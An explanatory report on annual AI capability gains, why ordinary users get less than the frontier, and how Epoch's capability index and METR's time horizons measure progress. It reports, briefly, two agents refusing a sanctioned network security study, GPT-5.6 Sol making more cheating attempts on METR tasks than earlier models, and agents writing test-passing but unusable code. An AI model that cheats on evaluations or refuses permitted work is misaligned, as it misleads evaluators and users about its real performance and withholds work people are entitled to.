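# Yearly gains in AI performance and the capability that non-specialist users leave untapped

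## What does "capability" mean, and how can users have less of it than the laboratories?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that build them, usually called laboratories, release stronger models every year, and researchers measure the improvement with standard tests. Many users are non-specialists, with no training in AI or programming, and they may get only part of the improvement or get it late. A laboratory may wait some months before releasing a new model, or offer it only on a more expensive plan. Customers who do have the new model may not use its strongest features, or may phrase their requests in a way that produces worse answers than the model can give.

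"Capability" means what a model can do with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computation. A "frontier model" is one that scores at or near the top of general capability measures at a given date. Neither term describes the results an individual user gets on a given day.

### How a model works and how researchers test it

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets those numbers. The laboratory first runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions, then adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions and solves problems. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that current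 models stay largely static after training because a model that keeps learning new tasks tends to get worse at the old ones. So a year of daily conversation does not change the parameters, though a product may store notes about the user and feed them back in. Improvements arrive when the company swaps in a new model or changes the software around the old one.

A model's performance depends on the computation used during inference, when it produces answers, as well as during training. Reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024, are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This uses more computation per answer and tends to help on hard problems. Extra inference compute can also change how models rank against each other. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5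 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

A model's results also depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In the newsletter *Import AI 438*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI had AI agents and ten human security professionals look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent hands out work to others, performed at the level of the professionals. Three existing agents found nothing, but one got stuck at the start and the other two refused the task, so their scores of zero are weak evidence of what their models could have done.

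Most frontier models are closed, meaning the laboratory keeps the parameters on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025.

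Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, contains 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations. By January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), frontier models could complete about 70% of them to the level of an industry expert. This result is a better guide to what the models can do than to what an office worker will get from them, because benchmark tasks are already written out, while an office worker has to write out the problem first. The 2026 edition of the Bengio report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness.

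### Capability, product and result

The claim that AI can handle a tax dispute could mean that the best available model can do so when someone sets it up well, that the product on a particular customer's phone can do so, or that this customer, in ordinary use, will get the dispute handled. People easily confuse these meanings, and the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

Suppose a self-employed carpenter gets a letter from the tax office disallowing the cost of a workshop and demanding the unpaid tax and a penalty within thirty days. Given the letter, past returns, receipts and a search tool, a frontier model plausibly has the capability to find the rule the office relied on, check the sums and draft an appeal that is candid about the weak receipts. The product may limit the carpenter's access to that capability, because their plan may offer a smaller model or accept only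 a few documents a day. The carpenter may also type only a single line asking whether a workshop is deductible. The model would then give a sound general explanation but no appeal, even though it had made no mistake.

Even the top of this range is hard to measure, because nobody can try every harness and every amount of computation. Goemans and colleagues call the absolute ceiling an increasingly elusive target, and report that developers increasingly ask a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" They have safety testing in mind, where the actor might be a criminal group, but the question also applies to the carpenter, who has a laptop, a free evening and perhaps twenty dollars. On this view, the laboratory gets much more out of a model than the carpenter does because it has far more resources. A published score is likewise best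 read as what one team got out of a model with one set-up.

### The steps from laboratory to user

A new model begins as an internal model, which the laboratory uses but has not released. If an employee had the carpenter's letter, they could give it to the new model before anyone outside the laboratory could.

Release can then come in stages. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced on 9 July 2026 that a new family of models was generally available, following a limited preview. In the technical document for that preview, OpenAI said the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The company also rated the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards to match. Safeguards against hacking or weapons work should rarely affect the carpenter's question about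 tax, but a staged release delays every use of the model, including harmless ones.

Price is another reason users can have less capability than the laboratories. GPT-5.6 came as three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest to run. A laboratory can therefore sell its best model to the public while many of its customers use a lesser one. OpenAI also has a free tier of ChatGPT, and its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) explains that advertising helps to fund it. In January 2026 the Plus plan cost $20 a month and included automatic access to reasoning models and tools. That is a small sum compared with a disputed tax bill, provided the carpenter knows what it buys. OpenAI points out that the same $20 takes a larger share of income in poorer countries. An open-weight model avoids the subscription price, but someone still has to supply the hardware and a harness,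 and a carpenter with thirty days to reply is unlikely to try that first.

The carpenter must then choose to use the AI, which means opening the app instead of calling an accountant or setting the letter aside, then picking the stronger model, attaching the documents and letting it search. Even some paying business customers had never used a reasoning model, according to OpenAI. Clark describes the ordinary user's path to these capabilities as a funnel that narrows a lot, because it requires curiosity, affordable access, the ability to turn curiosity into tasks, and free time. Claude took about five minutes to build a predator-prey simulation that had taken Clark several weeks a decade earlier, but Clark had time to try it only because a baby, a toddler and a spouse all happened to be asleep. Without such time and curiosity, Clark says, people ask a chatbot how to keep a turkey moist and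 see little of what has changed.

A carpenter who has the model open and wants to use it still needs skill. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports remarks that Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, made at a conference in February 2026. He said workers give AI tasks that are too small, treating a chatbot as a search engine, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. For the carpenter, "what is a tax appeal?" would be too small and "make this go away" too big. Knowledge of the subject also matters. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026), a newsletter essay by a professor of management, argues that experts get better work out of AI because they can see where it went wrong, and that models tend not to offer a useful idea unless the user knows to ask for it. An accountant might ask whether the penalty can be challenged separately from the tax, which the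 carpenter may not know to ask.

OpenAI divides obstacles of this kind into "access" and "agency", where agency means the ability and the incentive to put AI to real work. Internal models, staged releases and prices limit access, while choice and skill are matters of agency. The division is useful but a little too neat, because access and agency affect each other. For example, someone who has only asked a free chatbot small questions has seen little reason to pay for a better one.

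### The senses of "overhang"

Unused AI ability is usually called "capability overhang", but in older use an "overhang" was a surplus of computing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by a group that studies AI forecasting, describes a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software is written. Once one such system existed, there would probably soon be many, because owners could use their idle hardware to run it. If the software came first, while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry on a discussion site that published much of the early writing about AI risk, emphasizes algorithms instead, describing a new method that suddenly uses existing computers far better than the old one did. The term had acquired enough conflicting meanings that the title of another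 post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, proposes avoiding it.

By early 2023, "overhang" had come to refer to a surplus of ability within the model itself. About a week after the release of GPT-4, the software developer Willison (2023) quoted Clark as saying that the model had a capability overhang, because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. Some writers call this undiscovered ability an elicitation overhang. It concerns experts as much as anyone, and Goemans and colleagues still use "capability overhang" in roughly this way, for the difference between a model as its developer tested it and the same model with better tools or more computation. People disagree about whether the hidden ability is growing. One contributor to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a discussion on LessWrong, guessed that it had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because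 newer training methods already draw out much of what is easy to reach.

Around the turn of 2026, company executives began applying the phrase to customers. In December 2025 Satya Nadella of Microsoft wrote of a "model overhang", which Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* summarised as AI systems advancing faster than their effect on the world. OpenAI then published three differing definitions within a few days in January. OpenAI's report defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The company's essay of 18 January, which states its principles on the subject, defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), by the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, defines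 it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

These differences affect measurement. If the carpenter sends an excellent appeal and the tax office takes a year to answer, there is no gap in use, but the value has not yet arrived. Osborne's version compares people with each other, so the gap would be zero if everyone used AI equally badly. The headline figure in OpenAI's report compares heavy users with typical ones, which fits Osborne's wording better than the report's own. The company concedes that the figure is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the ceiling.

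OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the idea that its product is better than customers have noticed. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Simo predicted that the leader in AI would be whichever company turned frontier research into useful products. The idea has some support outside the company. Mollick, who sells books about AI but not AI products, defines the overhang as the gap between what models can do and "what almost anyone is doing with them". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used the term in much the same way in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*, and drew the less promotional conclusion that better models should not make anyone confident of fast deployment everywhere.

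This last sense, the gap between what available AI can do and what people typically do with it, is the clearest. The word "available" excludes a laboratory's unreleased models. Those models give the laboratory more capability than the public has, but people aren't neglecting that capability if they can't use it.

### Lag in time and loss through lack of skill

A lag is the time, measured in months, between the frontier first reaching some level of capability and a given group of users being able to reach it. A loss through lack of skill is a difference in performance between two people who have the same model on the same day, measured in test points or appeals won. The two are easy to confuse because both leave the user with less than the best performance.

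A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps them apart. Let F(t) be the capability of the frontier at time t, on some agreed scale. A group with lag L has access to F(t − L), and if its members lose s points through poor use, they obtain F(t − L) − s. Their total shortfall is then

F(t) − F(t − L) + s,

which comes to rL + s if the frontier rises steadily by r points a year. With made-up numbers, say 10 points a year, a lag of six months and a loss of 8 points, the shortfall is 5 + 8 = 13. If progress doubles in speed and nothing else changes, it becomes 10 + 8 = 18. The same six months now cost twice as much capability, while the loss through poor use stays where it was.

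Waiting also affects the two terms differently. A carpenter who waits a year will probably get today's frontier performance on a cheaper plan, but may well type the same one-line question. The sum's weak point is that it treats s as fixed. A better model might guess what the carpenter needed and ask for the letter, which would shrink s. Or it might do so much more with a full set of documents that the one-line question leaves more of its capability unused than before, which would increase s.

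## How can models of different years be measured on one scale?

The sum at the end of the last section assumed "some agreed scale" on which the frontier has a value at every date. No single benchmark provides one, because each can distinguish between the best models for only a limited time. A new benchmark is often so hard that every existing model scores near zero. Within a few years, or sometimes a few months, the best models all score near the maximum, and their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers call this saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much stronger. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older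 test of common sense.

Nobody can compare GPT-2 with o3 by giving both the same exam. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, works around this by combining many benchmarks into one index. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, uses a human expert's working time as its unit of measurement instead of exam points.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

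Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the exams together, from the same table of results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this to AI models. Its central formula is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

P is a model's expected score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1. The model's capability, θ, and the benchmark's difficulty, b, are on the same scale. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, a, sets how quickly the score climbs around that point.

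Suppose that a = 1 and that a new model has θ = 2 where its predecessor had θ = 1. The gain in score depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Score at θ = 1 | Score at θ = 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −2 (easy) | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| b = 1.5 (well matched) | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| b = 6 (very hard) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |

The same improvement would look like almost no progress to someone who followed only the easy benchmark, and like a leap to someone who followed only the well-matched one.

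Benchmarks also differ in slope, which is how steeply the expected score rises with a model's ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. To go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar strength, but it also saturates sooner.

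Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Suppose, again with a = 1, that an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. Its capability then equals the benchmark's difficulty, and we can set both to 0. A later model scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its θ must be about 2. It also scores 50% on a harder benchmark, which puts that benchmark at b = 2. A recent model, tested only on the harder benchmark, scores 73%, which is the formula's result for a model one unit above the difficulty. Its θ is therefore 3, three units above the old model's.

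A chain of single links would be unreliable, because scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes in advance. Ho and colleagues instead had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so they dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end could fit a wide range of capabilities.

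The fit determines only relative positions. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving the slopes. The zero and the unit therefore have to be chosen, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. The original paper set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, which gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. Epoch's index stretches and shifts these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Applying that rule to the paper's figures, with the June 2024 version of Sonnet at 1.81, gives GPT-4 a score of about 125. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between scores have no meaning, and these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 20% more capable than GPT-4.

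Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a best estimate and a range of plausible scores. The two anchor models have no range because Epoch fixes their scores by definition, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them. Epoch calculates all the values jointly, so an old model's score can change slightly when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested the model, as Epoch warns on the index's main page.

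Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability. They acknowledge that it does so imperfectly, but keep the assumption because it is simple and seems to work. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their fitted values account for about 81% of the variation in actual scores on average. The errors follow a pattern. Some Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the laboratories are optimising for different things. Two models with the same ECI may therefore differ considerably in how well they serve a particular user.

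Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its ECI without making it more useful. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

### Measuring in hours of human work

An ECI score of 150 means little to anyone who does not already know GPT-5. METR's unit, the 50% time horizon, is easier to picture. It is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs.

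To measure models on one scale, METR first assembles tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single software actions that take a person seconds, and the longest take more than twenty hours. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR then hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and times them on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. It uses an estimate when it has no reliable timing.

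Next, each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by the researcher Alexander Barry, gives the formula. In the notation used above it is

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is very nearly Epoch's formula, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR gets the difficulty from a stopwatch, while Epoch infers it from the models' own scores.

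Setting P to one half gives t = h. Setting it to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon,

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β),

which is always shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026. Someone who wants four successes out of five therefore has to hand over tasks about a tenth as long. Opus 4.6 is an extreme case. For the five other recent models that Metavert lists, the 80% horizon is between four and seven times shorter.

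An 80% success rate may still be too low for a person who cannot check the answer. Extending the same formula to 99% gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of around twenty seconds, but that figure is unreliable. In a note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. The whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks.

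A twelve-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every twelve-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This breakdown is more useful to a user than the average, because trying again helps only with the mixed third.

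METR also bases its human times on professionals who start each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would need less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. As Kwa points out, doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that people can hand over, since the remaining failures will probably be more complicated to sort out.

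### What happens when the tasks run out

METR published its method in March 2025 and released a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The revision changed the estimated horizons of models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, so the ratio between them grew from 16 to 59. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random noise, and says the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error. That is fair, but those margins are wide. A different and equally reasonable set of tasks can change the estimated speed of progress,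 as it did here.

Adding more long tasks helped only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert gives that model a horizon of about 17.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. Beyond 30 hours, there are no data to constrain the fitted curve, so its position depends on results from shorter tasks.

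Barry shows that a strictly better performance can lower a model's 50% horizon. When he altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a strong model does fail a few, the best fit is a shallow curve, which stays above one half for longer. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper. It then crosses one half sooner, but the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

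Other choices matter about as much. Most of METR's tasks are private, and excluding the public ones lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from a few machine-learning research problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the longest horizons too, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated. Barry's rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though he says he is still very uncertain about it. Most of the reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons, and many raise their 80% horizons, so the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons is probably somewhat exaggerated.

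Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and detected more attempts to cheat than in any public model it had run with the same basic harness. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.) R&D World reports three estimates of Sol's horizon, which differ in how they score cheating. The horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule; 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, if those attempts are discarded; and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The first seems the most relevant to users, since a faked solution doesn't help them, but it may understate what Sol can do when it attempts a task without cheating.

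METR has not replaced the 1.1 suite. It had announced no successor in its notes by mid-November 2026, and it last updated its time-horizon page in May. It has tried other measures instead. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark built with Epoch in which agents must recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. This can be consistent with a horizon of 12 or 17 hours, because rebuilding an existing program is unusually well-defined work and an agent has a great advantage when it can compare its version with a fixed target.

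*Think Fast*, a separate set of tests, has the same problem as METR's. It estimates how long a task models can do without writing out intermediate steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of its 37 benchmarks, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that the usual curve fitted less well as a result. Measuring task length in hours delays saturation but does not prevent it, because someone still has to write the longer tasks and pay people to do them.

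### Clean tasks and messy work

Critics of METR's chart often object that people draw conclusions about work in general from a narrow set of software tasks, and Kwa largely agrees. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models see screens poorly, and he estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also cannot explain why OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, even though price should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes.

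Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with a broader assessment and found that agents often wrote code that scored well but was not ready for use because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

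That is a large discount, but it applies to agents working without feedback. METR concludes that a naive reading of benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". A programmer who explains what is wrong with the rejected code might get an acceptable second version. A non-specialist could not do that, so the discount is probably larger for them than for experts. The self-employed carpenter in the last section is even further from METR's conditions, because no program can score a tax appeal and the tax office may reply with an unforeseen question.

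METR argues that such differences affect the level of the horizon much more than its rate of growth. It examined nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of improvement from very different starting points. If one kind of work has a horizon one fiftieth as long as software's, and both horizons double at the same pace, that work follows the same trend some years behind. This answers the complaint about domains better than the complaint about messiness, because the nine benchmarks all have clear scoring rules and so cannot show whether work without such rules follows the same trend.

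Kwa also concedes that the choice of tasks could make benchmarks overstate models' abilities, even if nobody intends it. Test designers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, and laboratories can train models on any task that a program can grade.

Kwa is more confident about the method's purpose, which was to measure the slope of the long-run trend. He says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon, which METR first put at 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The longest tasks in the original study were about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so getting one model's horizon wrong by a factor of two barely changes the slope. The same reasoning answers most complaints about the human timings, such as the exclusion of people who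 failed a task. It does not resolve one worry, which Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. The lengths of most of the long tasks are estimates, so if METR has consistently misjudged them, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

A more basic objection to both scales concerns equal intervals. We can say that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, only if one unit stands for the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. Celsius has this property, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as one from 20 to 30. Epoch says the ECI has it too, at least in theory, so a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

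Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. By themselves, test scores show only that one model beat another. Epoch's logistic curve turns the scores into distances. On a benchmark with a slope of one, the curve places a model that scores 88% two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. That distance depends on the choice of curve, because a different S-shaped curve might fit the same data equally well and give a different distance.

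Lewis says that fitting a different curve could alter the gap between two neighbouring releases but would leave the overall shape of the chart much the same. He notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. The choice of curve therefore does not undermine Epoch's long-run picture, but it makes small differences in ECI hard to interpret.

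Lewis is more worried that the tests change along with the models. Designers aim new benchmarks at tasks that current models can almost do. In 2024, as reasoning models arrived, designers also released a burst of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models excel. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Some of the acceleration in the ECI around that time might therefore come from tests that favoured the new models' strengths. He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

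METR's scale, which was built quite differently, shows a speed-up at about the same time, and the two scales agree closely. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, between METR's earlier and later estimates. But Lewis argues that METR's scale also joins different sets of tasks. Its shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another, and the second seems to separate models more sharply. Frontier models moved from the first collection to the second at around the time of the apparent speed-up, so the two scales may share a distortion. Until this is settled, their agreement about 2024 is weaker support than two independent measurements would be.

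Lewis objects that hours of work are a strange measure of ability, even though time horizons seem to have natural units, since two hours is twice one hour. METR gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If each minute were an equal step in capability, the 426-minute gain between them would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the same step is only about 40% of everything before it, which is still a lot for one update.

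His explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult recalls an answer from the times tables at once, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics could do in an afternoon. The student isn't a hundred times more able in any ordinary sense. If that is right, each doubling of the horizon is more likely to be an equal step in ability than each extra hour. METR's chart curves steeply upward when its axis shows hours, but becomes a fairly straight line like Epoch's when its axis shows doublings. When Epoch launched its index, it found that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling, so the two charts show largely the same data on different axes.

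This does not show which axis is right. Hours may be the right one, because employers pay for them. Lewis thinks economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, are the least bad option, though they depend on much besides the model. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same difficulty, suggests tracking specific milestones or putting sample outputs from different models side by side. Lewis also compares current AI measurement to early thermometry, when mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly between their fixed points and physicists did not yet have a theory to determine which was correct. Epoch AI calls its own work "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks together.

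The objection matters much more for some uses of these scales than for others. If either scale were stretched in some places and squeezed in others, with its marks kept in the same order, the sizes of the gaps between models would change, but the dates on which the frontier and a cheaper or downloadable model first passed a given level would not. A lag in months therefore doesn't require equal intervals. It requires only that the scale rank models correctly, which can still fail if a developer has tuned a model to the tests or if two models are too close to separate. The loss through lack of skill is harder to measure. Saying that someone loses 8 points through poor use but 5 by waiting six months means comparing gaps at different places on the scale, and neither Epoch nor METR can yet guarantee that those points are equal in size.

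## How much does AI improve in a year?

The best public models now gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with about 6 a year before reasoning models appeared. METR measures the length of software tasks that the best model can complete with a 50% success rate, and this length has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. The METR estimate is less certain than the ECI one, ranging from 3.6-fold to 17-fold a year depending on which models and tasks METR counts.

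### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI calculated the ECI rates from scores as of 1 September 2026. It fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to earlier-style models, using only those that had the highest score of their type on the day they came out. These were 13 reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and 10 earlier-style models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line also starts almost 5 points above the other line's value on the same day, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

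The benchmark slopes in the last section can be used to convert these points into test scores. Suppose the best model scores 20% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. A year later, the best model would score about 83% if the yearly gain were 14 points, and about 47% if it were 6. On WeirdML, which has a much shallower slope, the same gains starting from 20% would lead to scores of 43% and 29%.

Two models are enough to check the rate by hand. GPT-5, fixed at 150.0, came out on 7 August 2025, and Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, came out on 9 June 2026. That is a gain of 12.5 points in 306 days, or about 15 points a year. But Fable 5's 90% range runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to between 11 and 19 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI fit put Fable 5 at 161.0, which would make the rate 13 points a year. A line fitted through 13 models is less sensitive to any one score, though individual models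 still fall a point or two away from it.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Value of the line that day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sept 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
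| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

In the September data, no model released after Fable 5 set a record, including Opus 5. By mid-August, the line was 2 points above the best available model's score. This could be the start of a slowdown, but the best score was just as far below the line in October 2025 and was back on it by December, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1.

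GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are too recent to appear in this data. On the extended trend line, a frontier model released in early November 2026 would score about 168. Any score between 164 and 174 would be within Epoch's 90% range for the next release, so only a very surprising result would count against the trend. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That index uses a different scale, so its scores cannot be compared with Epoch's.

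### Why an earlier estimate was 15 and 8

In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated gains of 8.3 points a year before a break on 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch fitted the trend lines and where it started them.

The earlier analysis included models from before 2023, when progress was quick. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scored 104, and GPT-4 scored 126 about fifteen months later. Gopher's score is uncertain, with a range of 82 to 110, because few benchmark results exist for models that old. After GPT-4, the top score hardly rose for almost a year. In the newer data, the next model to set a record was Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. A trend line that starts with GPT-4 therefore leaves out the rapid gains before it but includes the slow year after it, which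 makes the early rate look slower.

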